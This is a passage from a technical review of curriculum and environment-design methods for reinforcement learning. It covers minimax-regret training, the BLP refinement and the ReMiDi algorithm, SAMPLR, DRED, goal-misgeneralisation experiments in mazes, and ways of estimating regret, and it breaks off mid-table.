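Round 1 is the ordinary game, which ends at an equilibrium with a policy π₁ and an adversary's distribution Λ₁. Round 2 is the refined game with π = π₁ and Θ′ containing every level that has positive probability under Λ₁. Round 3 fixes the behaviour of the round 2 policy on the levels from both earlier rounds, and so on. Once every level has had positive probability in some round, the student's policy is a BLP policy.

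The restriction on the student applies to trajectories, not to whole levels. Suppose an ordinary maze begins with the same corridor as the T-mazes. The student must still choose its turn at that junction at random, with equal odds, but it can learn freely again once it sees something that no T-maze contains. If a wrong turn lowers the return by 0.072, as in the earlier example of a 20-step detour, the student still has an average regret of 0.036 in this maze because it takes the wrong turn half the time.

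### What each round preserves and what it improves

Beukman and colleagues prove a theorem with three parts. If every round reaches equilibrium, the following holds after each one:

1. The student's regret on the levels from earlier rounds stays the same. The student cannot change its behaviour after any trajectory that occurs on those levels, so its return there cannot change either.
2. The student's largest regret on the remaining levels does not rise. The previous policy satisfies the restriction, so the student could always keep it. The new policy must do at least as well by this measure.
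3. The student still has a minimax-regret policy. Its regret has not changed on the old levels and its largest regret has not risen on the others, so its largest regret overall is still r*.

The theorem does not guarantee that regret on the remaining levels will fall. Regret may stay the same if the fixed behaviour prevents the student from doing better on those levels. A developer can stop after any round, because the three statements hold after each one. If the largest regret on the remaining levels reaches 0, further rounds cannot reduce it.

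The name includes the word "Bayesian" because another theorem shows that a BLP policy acts consistently with a Perfect Bayesian policy, a concept from game theory. After every trajectory, a Perfect Bayesian policy is optimal for some belief about which level the student is in. That belief must also follow Bayes' rule, unless the student has just observed something it had given zero probability, in which case the rule doesn't apply.

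For a BLP policy, the belief comes from the earliest adversary whose levels could have produced the current trajectory. In the T-maze corridor, that adversary is Λ₁, which puts the goal on each side half the time, so turning left or right at random is as good as any other choice. Λ₁ never chooses an ordinary maze, so in ordinary mazes the belief comes from a later adversary. A policy that stands still in every ordinary maze cannot be BLP, because standing still is a bad choice in any of them.

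The theorem covers only trajectories that can occur under the student's own policy. How the student would act after any other trajectory does not affect its return.

### Two T-mazes and one ordinary maze

Suppose the level space contains only three levels: a T-maze with the goal on the left, a T-maze with the goal on the right, and an ordinary maze in which success gives a reward of 0.9.

After round 1, as after standard training, the student turns left or right with equal probability in the T-mazes and may or may not solve the ordinary maze. In round 2, the adversary can choose only the ordinary maze. The student can learn to solve it without changing what it does in the T-mazes, because the two kinds of level look different from the start.

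| | Regret, goal on the left | Regret, goal on the right | Regret in the ordinary maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | Between 0 and 0.9 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this example BLP gives up nothing in return for the improvement, since the largest regret is 1 in both rows.

The same procedure would help the agent that deals with broken kettles. Round 1 would settle how it treats the silent customers, with a regret of 0.75. In round 2 the adversary could send only customers who state what they want, and the agent's success rate with them could rise from a little over 25% to 100%.

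### Why BLP does not solve the game afresh after every trajectory

Beukman and colleagues give counterexamples to two versions of a seemingly simpler objective, which requires minimax regret separately after every trajectory, over the levels still possible at that point.

One version measures regret over the whole episode, which can create requirements that no policy can satisfy together. Suppose two levels look the same at first but need different first actions, and the next observation reveals which level it is. Once the level is known, minimax regret over that level alone requires having taken its best first action. No policy can meet this requirement for both levels, because the initial observation doesn't distinguish them.

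The other version counts only the return from the current point onwards. The counterexample is the $100 bet on which of two levels the agent is in. Before it bets, the agent lands in one of two states, and the state matches the level 99% of the time. If the agent always bets on the matching level, it wins an average of $98 out of a possible $100, so its regret is 2 on both levels. But after it lands in a state, both levels are still possible, and minimax regret ignores how likely each one is. The agent therefore faces a game of matching pennies and tosses a coin to choose its bet. If it does this in both states, it wins nothing on average, and its regret over the whole episode is 100.

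Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. A plan that was optimal at the start is no longer optimal later, even though it allowed for everything the agent has since learned. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) credits Epstein and Le Breton with showing that, under minimal assumptions, this affects essentially every decision rule that does not maximise expected utility. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) derives a dynamically consistent form of minimax regret. BLP avoids the problem more simply. A later round can change the student's behaviour only after trajectories that never occurred in earlier rounds, so it cannot undo a compromise that an earlier round required.

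### ReMiDi, an algorithm for finding a BLP policy

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) follows the definition closely. In each round, it creates a new adversary and a new policy and trains them to equilibrium. The student acts on a combined policy, which uses the earliest policy that covers the current trajectory. The algorithm uses and updates the new policy only on trajectories that no earlier policy covers. With exact equilibria and enough rounds, the combined policy is a BLP policy.

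The version that Beukman and colleagues tested makes several approximations. It is built on PLR⊥, with a separate buffer of levels for each adversary:

1. The program runs PLR⊥ on the first buffer for a fixed period and assumes that training has reached equilibrium by the end.
2. It starts a second, empty buffer. To test a new level, it runs the student on it and performs the same actions on every level in the earlier buffers.
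3. If an earlier level produces exactly the same observations throughout, the program rejects the new level. Otherwise the new level can enter the buffer if its regret is high enough.
4. The student trains on the new buffer, but the program skips the parts of each trajectory that also occur on an earlier level.
5. The program repeats this for a fixed number of buffers and stays with the last one until training ends.

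The maze experiments used four buffers, and the lever and robotics experiments used two. The program also trains a single network instead of one policy per round. All of the student's behaviour depends on the same weights, so an update for an ordinary maze can also change what the student does in a T-maze. The researchers suggest occasionally training on the earlier buffers to prevent this, but they left it out for simplicity.

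### Experiments with irreducible regret

All the experiments include levels with high irreducible regret. They score levels by exact regret, except in the robotics experiment, where the best possible return had to be approximated. Using exact regret tests the minimax-regret objective itself, without estimation error.

**A game with six levels.** In each level the student makes one choice between actions A and B. When every level has its own observation, ordinary minimax-regret training reaches zero regret everywhere. The researchers then gave the levels shared observations in pairs, so that the student could no longer tell the two levels in a pair apart:

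| Pair | Reward for A and B in one level | Reward for A and B in the other | Best probability of choosing A | Largest regret at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, −0.7 | 87.5% | 0.175 |
| 2 | −0.7, 0.7 | 0.1, −0.1 | 12.5% | 0.175 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 50% | 1 |

Because of pair 3, the worst-case regret cannot go below 1, so a minimax-regret student can have a regret of up to 1 in the other pairs, even though 0.175 is possible there. Over 50 training runs, the ordinary adversary soon chose only levels from pair 3, and the student did not reach the lowest possible regret in the other pairs. ReMiDi's first adversary also settled on pair 3, but its later adversaries chose the other levels, and the student reached the lowest possible regret in every pair.

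**T-mazes and ordinary mazes.** The generator produced a T-maze half the time and an ordinary maze with 25 walls otherwise. The researchers ran each method ten times and tested the students on a standard set of hand-designed ordinary mazes. ReMiDi trained on T-mazes at first, then rejected new ones because they produced the same observations as those in its first buffer. Its students solved more of the test mazes than students trained with PLR⊥ or with a return-minimising adversary.

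In the blindfolded variant, the student's observations were all zeros in half of the generated mazes. The student cannot see the goal in these mazes, so they have high irreducible regret, and PLR⊥ trained almost exclusively on them. ReMiDi again did better on the test mazes, but the PLR⊥ students still solved many of them. Unlike a T-maze, a blindfolded maze requires the student to move around and find a goal, and some of that skill evidently carried over. The harm from stagnation therefore depends on how much the student can learn from the levels on which training stalls.

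**The lever game.** The student has to pull the correct lever out of 64. In half of the levels it can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In the rest the answer is hidden and the rewards are 10 and −10. If the student guesses at random when the answer is hidden, its average return is

10 × 1/64 − 10 × 63/64 ≈ −9.7

When the answer is hidden, the best possible return is 10, so the student's regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, even a student that always pulls a wrong lever has a regret of only 1 − (−1) = 2. A regret-maximising adversary will therefore always hide the answer.

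The results matched this calculation. With hidden answers, both PLR⊥ and ReMiDi succeeded about 1.6% of the time, which is the rate of random guessing and the best any student can guarantee. Both students satisfy minimax regret, but with visible answers the ReMiDi student always pulled the correct lever, while the PLR⊥ student failed because it had hardly ever trained on such levels.

This result does not require larger rewards for hidden answers. With rewards of 1 and −1 in both cases, training would in theory still stall once the student pulled the correct visible lever more than one time in 64, just as the agent with the broken kettles stalled a little above 25%.

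**Simulated robots.** The robotics experiment used Brax, a physics simulator, with episodes of 100 steps. In one type of level the robot had to walk forward while the adversary scaled its actions up or down. In the other type, the robot had to choose the correct sign for one component of its action without any clue, and it received 10,000 or −10,000. A coin toss on that choice has a regret of 10,000, far more than the robots could gain or lose by walking. The robot could see which type of level it was in. The table gives the average return from walking without disturbances, with the standard deviation over ten training runs:

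| Robot | PLR⊥ | Return minimisation | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 ± 2 | −49 ± 4 | 257 ± 35 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 ± 14 | −16 ± 3 | 321 ± 16 |
| Hopper | 67 ± 19 | 86 ± 15 | 193 ± 2 |
| Walker | 126 ± 68 | 148 ± 67 | 344 ± 21 |

PLR⊥ and return minimisation both trained mainly on the guessing levels, so their robots had little practice at walking.

These results are good evidence that stagnation can happen and that removing the stalled levels restores learning, but they are weaker evidence for ReMiDi as a general training method. The researchers designed the environments to cause the stall, and they did not compare ReMiDi with domain randomisation. In the maze and lever experiments, domain randomisation would have spent half of its training on the levels that PLR⊥ neglected, so it might also have avoided the stall.

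### When fixed behaviour harms later levels

BLP can lock in the wrong behaviour if several minimax-regret policies are equally good in round 1 but differ on later levels. Suppose the student can also stop at the junction of a T-maze, for a reward of 0, and we add a "stop maze" that looks exactly like the T-mazes but gives 0.5 for stopping and 0 for turning either way.

| Student | Regret, goal on the left | Regret, goal on the right | Regret in the stop maze |
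|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin between left and right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always stops | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both students have a minimax-regret policy. In round 1 the adversary plays only the two T-mazes, where tossing a coin and stopping both earn 0 on average, so the student could learn either. If it settles on the coin toss, that behaviour stays fixed. When the adversary chooses the stop maze in round 2, the student has to keep tossing its coin there and loses 0.5. Always stopping would have avoided this loss and earned the same average in the T-mazes.

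A student's policy can be consistent with a Perfect Bayesian policy and still produce this outcome. Λ₁ gives the stop maze zero probability, and the coin toss is optimal for a student that believes Λ₁. If the adversary chose the stop maze even 1% of the time and divided the rest equally between the T-mazes, stopping would earn 0.005 on average and the coin toss would average zero. An adversary that gives every level at least a minimum probability, like the one in the convergence proof of Monette and colleagues, would therefore lead a return-maximising student to stop.

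The loss can be almost as large as r*. If the reward for stopping in the stop maze were 0.99, the adversary would still choose only the T-mazes in round 1, and a student that learned to toss a coin would lose 0.99. The same could happen in customer service if an agent can refund, replace or hand the case to a colleague. Round 1 might teach the agent to guess between a refund and a replacement when the message is ambiguous, even though a few customers who send the same message have a problem that only a colleague can solve.

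Lexicographic minimax regret would choose the student that always stops. This rule lists each policy's regrets from largest to smallest. It compares the largest regrets first and, if they are equal, moves on to the next largest until it finds a difference. For the two students above, the lists are 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, 1, 0, so the rule selects the second. An example from Beukman and colleagues shows how this differs from the simpler decision rules:

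| Action | Returns in three states | Regrets | Regrets in order of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100, −90, −90 | 0, 91, 90 | 91, 90, 0 |
| 2 | −100, −2, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −101, −1, −1 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | −101, 1, −2 | 1, 0, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |

Actions 1 and 2 tie under maximin because both have a lowest return of −100. Actions 3 and 4 tie under minimax regret because both have a largest regret of 2. Lexicographic minimax regret selects action 4 because its smallest regret is 0, while action 3's is 1.

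BLP breaks ties using only levels that the student can tell apart from those with the highest regret, while lexicographic minimax regret uses every level. Beukman and colleagues leave this stricter rule to future work. They also suggest training on new levels without letting performance on old levels get worse. This would constrain the student's returns instead of its actions, so the student could switch from tossing a coin to stopping. However, the program would have to keep measuring performance on all the old levels, and measurement errors could hide a decline.

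### What a developer needs in order to use BLP

ReMiDi must determine whether a trajectory could have occurred on an earlier level. In the experiments, it could do this exactly because the environments were deterministic. Even so, with 256 levels in each of four buffers, testing a new level for the last buffer meant checking up to 768 earlier levels.

Chance makes the problem harder, because a simulated customer played by a language model might send almost any message with some tiny probability. Under a literal reading of the definition, nearly every conversation would then be realisable after round 1, and the later rounds could change very little. Beukman and colleagues suggest learning to estimate how likely a trajectory is on the earlier levels and ignoring probabilities below a threshold. The student could then change its behaviour after trajectories that do occasionally occur on those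 levels, so its regret there would no longer stay exactly the same. The total effect may not be small even with a low threshold, because many rare conversations can add up to a substantial share of all conversations.

The number of rounds can also be very large. Each round removes at least one level, so there are at most as many rounds as levels, but a maze generator that can place a wall on any of 40 tiles can produce over a trillion mazes. The experiments used only two or four rounds, which was enough because each environment had one large group of levels with irreducible regret. If an environment has dozens of such groups with different amounts of regret, training might need a round for each before it reaches the levels where the student can still improve.

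Stopping a round too early is another risk. If the student still turns left 70% of the time when round 1 ends, its regret is 1.4 in the T-maze with the goal on the right. The later rounds preserve this behaviour, so the final policy's largest regret is at least 1.4 instead of 1. Ordinary training could still correct the mistake. The student in ReMiDi might drift away from the mistake, since all its behaviour depends on one network, but it could equally drift away from correct behaviour.

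### Later approaches to the same problem

Most research on curricula in 2025 and 2026 has taken other directions. Beukman also worked on Monette and colleagues' convergence proof, which does not use BLP. Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep the ordinary minimax-regret objective. *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* try to estimate regret more accurately, but better estimates alone would not prevent stagnation. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* selects levels by learnability instead of regret.

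Some irreducible regret disappears if someone can identify the level before the agent starts. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. They give the example of a rescue team that prepares for several possible layouts of a disaster area and learns the actual layout just before the mission. The team cannot train for every layout, so it prepares a small number of plans, k, and picks the best one once it knows the layout. The aim is to choose the k plans that minimize the largest regret over all layouts, assuming the team uses the best plan for each.

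With one deterministic policy, the largest regret in the T-mazes is 2. With two, one that always turns left and one that always turns right, it is 0. In every benchmark Lutz and colleagues tested, adding the second policy reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. A second policy may help less in other problems. If four customers send the same message and each needs a different department, three deterministic policies still leave one customer with a regret of 1, and only a fourth policy removes it.

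The algorithm from Lutz and colleagues searches for the best way to divide the environments into k groups and the best policy for each group. It discards partial solutions that cannot beat the best solution found so far. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even when k is 1, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof concerns deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so it does not directly apply to the students in BLP, which can act randomly and use memory. Preparing several policies also does not help an agent that must act before anyone knows which level it is in, as the student in the T-mazes must.

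## What the worst-case bound ignores: likelihood, reward scale and the alternatives considered

Minimax regret depends only on the largest regret over all levels, not on how often each level occurs. A level that an agent will meet once in a million episodes can determine the policy as much as one it will meet often.

Suppose a car approaches a stretch of road that may have invisible black ice, and it can drive fast or slowly:

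| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Driving fast has a regret of 0.6 on ice, and driving slowly has a regret of 0.4 on a dry road. A student that drives fast 40% of the time has a regret of 0.24 on both roads, which is the smallest worst case it can achieve. This calculation ignores how often roads are icy. If one road in a million is icy, a car that always drives fast earns almost exactly 1 on average, while the minimax-regret student earns 0.76. The student gives up 0.24 on nearly every trip to earn 0.36 instead of 0 on the rare icy one.

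### How a curriculum distorts the student's beliefs

At equilibrium the adversary makes 40% of the roads icy, because the student then earns 0.6 on average at either speed. A student that maximises its return on these roads behaves as if 40% of roads were icy everywhere. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift.

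The distortion follows from Bayes' rule. After the student has observed a history τ, the probability that it is in level θ is

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

The curriculum changes P(θ), the frequency of each level, but not P(τ | θ). Suppose 1% of real roads are icy, and a warning light comes on for 90% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. When the light comes on, the probability of ice is about 8% on real roads. If the curriculum makes 40% of roads icy, that probability is 86% in training. Driving slowly is better only when ice is more than 40% likely, so the student learns to slow down at a warning it should ignore on real roads.

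If the history reveals the level, the student's belief is correct under any curriculum that includes every level that can really occur. The problem therefore arises only for parameters that remain uncertain, which Jiang and colleagues call aleatoric. One remedy, which they call naive grounding, is to draw these parameters from their true distribution and let the curriculum control only the rest. However, the student then hardly ever practises on ice.

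### Training on corrected consequences

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the student learns from them. It extends robust level replay. At each step of a replayed level:

1. The program calculates how likely each value of the hidden parameters is, given the true distribution and what the student has observed so far, and draws one value.
2. It copies the current physical state into a second simulator that uses the drawn value.
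3. It applies the student's action there and trains the student on the resulting reward and next state.

The episode continues in the first simulator. If the curriculum has put ice ahead, the car skids and the student practices recovering, but the outcomes it learns from occur at their true frequencies.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a student within ε of optimal on the levels with the highest regret is within ε of optimal on every level that can occur. In this theorem, however, "optimal" refers to the average return over the hidden parameters, given what the student has seen. If one road in a million is icy, SAMPLR's student should always drive fast, and its regret on the icy road would be 0.6, compared with 0.24 for the minimax-regret student. The original bound on each level therefore no longer holds under SAMPLR wherever the student cannot tell levels apart.

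The method also needs a simulator that the program can reset to any state, and it needs the true distribution of the hidden parameters. A company that simulates customers might estimate from its records how many people who write "my order is wrong" want a refund, but it would have no such records for a new product.

The researchers first tested the problem in a game where the student kicks through up to eight locked rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is right in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, and the banana is right in the rest and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana therefore averages 3.0, and always choosing the apple averages 2.1. Domain randomisation levelled off at a return of about 1.0, and PLR⊥ did even worse.

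The minimax-regret policy itself would have been a reasonable choice in this game, picking the apple 23% of the time and earning about 2.8. But PLR⊥ kept alternating between mostly apple levels and mostly banana levels, which changed the best choice each time. With naive grounding, the share of apple levels stayed at 70% while the number of rooms grew, and students learned to choose the banana. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding here because the hidden parameter affects only the final reward.

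The second test was a car-racing simulator with invisible ice. In training, each track had its own probability of ice per tile, with an average of about 6%. The researchers then tested the students on Formula One circuits. The table gives average returns and standard errors over ten training runs:

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | PLR⊥ | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
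| As in training | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding at realistic rates of ice and significantly better at 40% and above. This is close to a best case for the method, since it had the exact distribution of ice and a perfect copy of the simulator.

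### Anchoring the generator to sampled levels

SAMPLR corrects the frequencies of hidden parameters within a given set of levels, but the set may be too broad. A simulator can usually produce far more levels than an agent will meet, and some may require the opposite behaviour from the ones it will meet. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) built a grid task with this property in *DRED*. The student sees only its immediate surroundings. In the levels it will face, moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it, so a good student heads for the moss. The simulator can also produce levels where this pattern is reversed, and training on those would teach the student to rely less on a clue that is reliable in the levels it will face.

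Their method, data-regularised environment design (DRED), starts from 512 levels sampled from the target distribution. Before the student trains, a generative network learns to compress these levels into short codes and to turn codes back into levels. DRED creates new levels by blending the codes of two sampled ones, and discards any that the student never solves during a trial. The student trains mainly on the original levels at first, then gradually uses more of the generated ones. DRED gives high scores to levels where the student predicts its own return badly, so it does not inherit the minimax-regret guarantee.

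Garcin and colleagues compared DRED with domain randomisation, PLR⊥ and ACCEL, which edits stored levels, as well as with two methods that used only the 512 samples. They trained each method five times:

- On 2,048 new levels from the target distribution, DRED's students earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method.
- On 448 unusual levels that still followed the moss-and-lava pattern, they solved twice as many as students trained with domain randomisation, the next best method.
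- On 216 levels with nine times the area, they solved three times as many as the next best method.

The methods that generated levels without regard to the target did poorly even on the 512 sampled levels. This suggests they trained students on the wrong distribution, since a student that had only memorised its training levels would have done well on those 512.

DRED could be expected to have some advantage because it had information about the target that most of its competitors lacked. A fairer comparison is with a variant of ACCEL that started from the same 512 levels, though its edits soon moved it away from the target distribution. Another variant made the same kind of edits but kept returning to the original levels, especially early on, and it ranked second to DRED in all three tests. Much of the benefit therefore comes from continuing to train on the original levels, and the generative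 network adds to it.

### When rare levels reveal the wrong goal

Keeping close to the usual distribution is also risky, because it can hide that an agent has learned the wrong goal. The mouse that always runs to the corner reveals its mistake only in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something its designers did not intend.

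Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common the revealing levels must be for a student to learn the right goal. They built three tasks in 13-by-13-tile mazes that the student could see in full, and varied the share of revealing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. They then tested each student on 256 levels from the revealing generator.

| Task | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels | Share that domain randomisation needed |
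|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same tile | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third task only opening chests earns a reward, but a student that trains where keys are scarce may learn to value keys for their own sake. At shares below those in the table, students trained by domain randomisation still did well on ordinary levels. On the revealing levels they went to the corner, took the dish or hoarded keys, which is evidence that they had learned a different goal rather than failed to learn.

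PLR⊥ and ACCEL trained on revealing levels far more often than the generator produced them, because a student with the wrong goal has high regret on those levels. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of generated levels were revealing. With access to the exact best return, ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero that the researchers tested, including one level in 100,000. The one clear exception was in the keys task, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best return.

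When revealing levels were very rare in the dish task, domain randomisation trained for 1.5 billion steps still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. In the corner task, about 80% of the levels that a return-minimising adversary stored under most settings were unsolvable, and its students failed even on ordinary levels.

The thresholds depend on task design. In the dish task, the student's input represented the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers represented each once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low shares.

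These results are consistent with those from the icy roads and the moss. Giving rare levels extra weight does little harm to performance on common levels when the student can recognise the rare ones, but may do much more when it cannot. The mouse can see the cheese, so learning to find it elsewhere does not make it worse at finding it in the corner, but the driver cannot see the ice, so caution on icy roads also slows the car on dry ones.

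Anchoring could even hide the levels that reveal a wrong goal. If the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of mazes, a sample of 512 mazes has a 60% chance of containing no such maze. A generator that learns from that sample would be unlikely to move the cheese. By contrast, ACCEL prevented the failure when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let its edits move the cheese to any free tile, even though the original generator always put the cheese in the corner.

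Their argument also assumes that the reward function is correct on rare levels, where developers are least likely to have checked it. If a simulated shop rewards the agent for granting a refund it should have refused, an adversary that seeks out high regret would repeatedly train the agent on that mistake.

### Multiplying one family's rewards by ten

Regret is measured in the same units as reward, so which levels the adversary chooses depends on how the developer scales rewards in different parts of the level space. Suppose an agent handles billing and delivery cases, and some policy succeeds in all of them.

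| Family | Agent's success rate | Regret if every success pays 1 | Regret if a delivery success pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Delivery | 90% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With equal rewards, the adversary sends billing cases, where the agent is weaker. If the reward for a delivery success is raised to 10, the adversary sends delivery cases instead, until the agent succeeds in 94% of them. The bound also becomes much less useful for billing. If the largest regret is 1, the agent succeeds in at least 90% of delivery cases but might fail every billing case.

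When one policy can be optimal everywhere, the multiplier changes the order of training but not the policy at an exact equilibrium. It does change the policy when the student faces a trade-off. If returns on dry roads are ten times as large, the minimax-regret driver goes fast 87% of the time instead of 40%.

The developer may intend a larger reward, for example if delivery mistakes cost the company ten times as much. In other cases the difference is an accident of how someone wrote the simulator. The tenfold reward in the lever game was deliberate, but a similar effect may have arisen unintentionally on the icy tracks. PLR⊥ showed the student less ice there than domain randomisation did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that tracks without ice allow higher returns and therefore higher regret.

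A developer could divide the regret on each level by the best possible return there. This removes the effect of the multiplier, but a trivial task would then count as much as an important one, and the method would lose its preference for easy levels. In the earlier example of two mazes with best returns of 0.9 and 0.6, a student that fails both would have a regret of 1 in each.

Adding a constant to every return on a level does not change the regret there, because the constant cancels when we subtract the student's return from the best one. But it could make an adversary that minimises return switch to another level.

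### How an unchosen policy can change the choice

Regret also depends on which policies count as possible. Suppose the student must choose one deterministic policy, and there are two levels:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Largest regret with A and B | Largest regret with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 7 | not available | 7 |

Minimax regret selects A when only A and B are available. Adding C raises the best return on level 2 from 4 to 7, which adds 3 to the regret of both A and B there. Level 2 was already A's worst level, so A's largest regret rises to 7. B's worst level is still level 1, so its largest regret stays at 6. The rule now selects B, even though the returns of A and B have not changed and the student does not use C.

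This dependence remains when the student can randomise. With only A and B available, a randomising student plays B 40% of the time. Suppose a policy D is added that earns −100 on level 1 and 7 on level 2. D does too badly on level 1 to be worth playing even occasionally, but it raises the benchmark on level 2, so the student should now play B 70% of the time.

Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because it can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance* states a condition of this kind. If an option is a correct choice from a small set but not from a larger one, then at least one of the added options must be a correct choice from the larger set. Combined with another consistency condition, this is equivalent to one of Chernoff's postulates.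 Minimax regret violates the condition in the example with A, B and C because it switches from A to B, which was already in the smaller set.

Maximin and average return do not have this problem, because each policy's score depends only on its own returns, so C cannot affect how A compares with B. But maximin can recommend ignoring useful information, as Savage objected, and an average requires probabilities for the levels. In 1954 Savage himself developed axioms that lead to maximising expected utility under the decision-maker's own probabilities.

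Milnor, and later Puppe and Schlag (2009) and Stoye (2011), derived minimax regret from sets of axioms. None of these sets can include the independence principle in full, because minimax regret violates it. A defender can reply that C is relevant even if nobody chooses it, because it shows that a return of 7 was achievable on level 2. A policy that earns 0 there therefore falls further short than it seemed to. This reply is persuasive if the aim is to stay close to the best achievable return, but less so if only the returns themselves matter.

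The dependence is also limited, because a new policy changes the regret of existing ones only if it beats the previous best return on at least one level.

### Choosing the levels and the comparison policy

Minimax regret does not require probabilities, but the developer still has to decide which levels to include. Leaving a level out is like giving it a probability of zero, while any level that is included can set the bound for all the others. A sensible level set excludes situations that cannot occur after deployment, such as the reversed moss pattern, but keeps rare ones that could reveal a wrong goal. Duplicate levels are not a concern in theory, because splitting one level into two identical ones can change a uniform average but not the largest regret.

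The policy that minimizes worst-case regret also depends on which policies the student is compared with. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a form of regret in which the benchmark on each level is the best return of any policy in a chosen set Φ. Suppose the student can learn only policy A or B, and a human expert would follow policy C. To minimize its worst-case regret, the student should adopt A if Φ contains only the policies it can learn, but B if Φ also contains the expert's, even though it can never match the expert's result on level 2.

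Restricting Φ to policies that cannot see the level does not remove irreducible regret. In the T-mazes, "always turn left" and "always turn right" would both remain in Φ, and each would set the benchmark in the maze where it is the better policy. A larger network may also be able to learn policies that a smaller one cannot, which raises the benchmark if Φ includes everything the student could learn. A developer comparing the worst-case regret of two students should therefore measure both against the same set of policies.

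## How regret is estimated and where the estimates mislead

To calculate the regret on a level, a program needs the student's return and the best possible return. It can estimate the student's return by running the student a few times, but finding the best possible return usually means finding the best policy for that level. In a small maze, a program can do this by computing the shortest path. For a racing car or a simulated customer, the developer might have to train a separate agent on every level the adversary considers. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with limited computing power, estimating regret more accurately means estimating it for fewer levels.

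Developers replace the best possible return with something easier to compute. The adversary then maximises an estimate of regret, so the equilibrium guarantees for exact regret no longer apply automatically.

### Three common estimators

**PAIRED's estimate** compares two agents that each play the level k times:

max(A₁, …, A_k) − (S₁ + … + S_k)/k

PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the antagonist's returns with the student's, so the estimate is too low when both fail. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* shows this in mazes with a key and a locked door. Students trained with PAIRED did about as well as those trained with domain randomisation in ordinary mazes, but extremely poorly in test mazes where they had to unlock the door.

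Two other estimators need no second agent. Both use the value function V, which predicts the student's return from the current observation onwards. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train one anyway. The difference between what happens in one step and what V predicted is

δ_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t)

where o_t is the observation at step t.

**Positive value loss (PVL)** averages the pleasant surprises in an episode of T steps:

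PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, gives distant surprises less weight. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the student earned from step t onwards minus the return it predicted. PVL therefore measures how far the student exceeds its own predictions and ignores any shortfall.

Jiang and colleagues call this estimate highly biased, because the predictions depend on the student's current policy, which may be poor. Suppose a student always takes 100 steps in a maze that needs only 20. With the maze reward described earlier and a limit of 250 steps, it earns 0.64 out of a possible 0.93, so its regret is 0.29. If it correctly predicts 0.64, it has no prediction error, so PVL is 0.

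**Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC)** uses the student's record on the level, R_max, which is its highest return there so far in training:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t))

If the same student once found the 20-step path, MaxMC gives the correct regret of 0.29. A student that has played the level only once or twice may not have found a good path yet, so the estimate can be too low.

MaxMC is also misleading when rewards arrive throughout an episode. R_max includes all of them, but V(o_t) includes only those still to come, so the difference grows towards the end even if the student plays perfectly. Jiang and colleagues avoided this in their car-racing experiments by subtracting only the value predicted at the start of the episode.

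### How taking the maximum invents regret

Suppose the reward depends only on a fair coin toss, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever the agent does. The best possible expected return is 0.5, which the student achieves, so the true regret is 0. But the antagonist's best return over k attempts is 0 only if every toss lands tails, which has probability 2^(−k), so its best return averages 1 − 2^(−k).

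| Antagonist's attempts | Average of its best attempt | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
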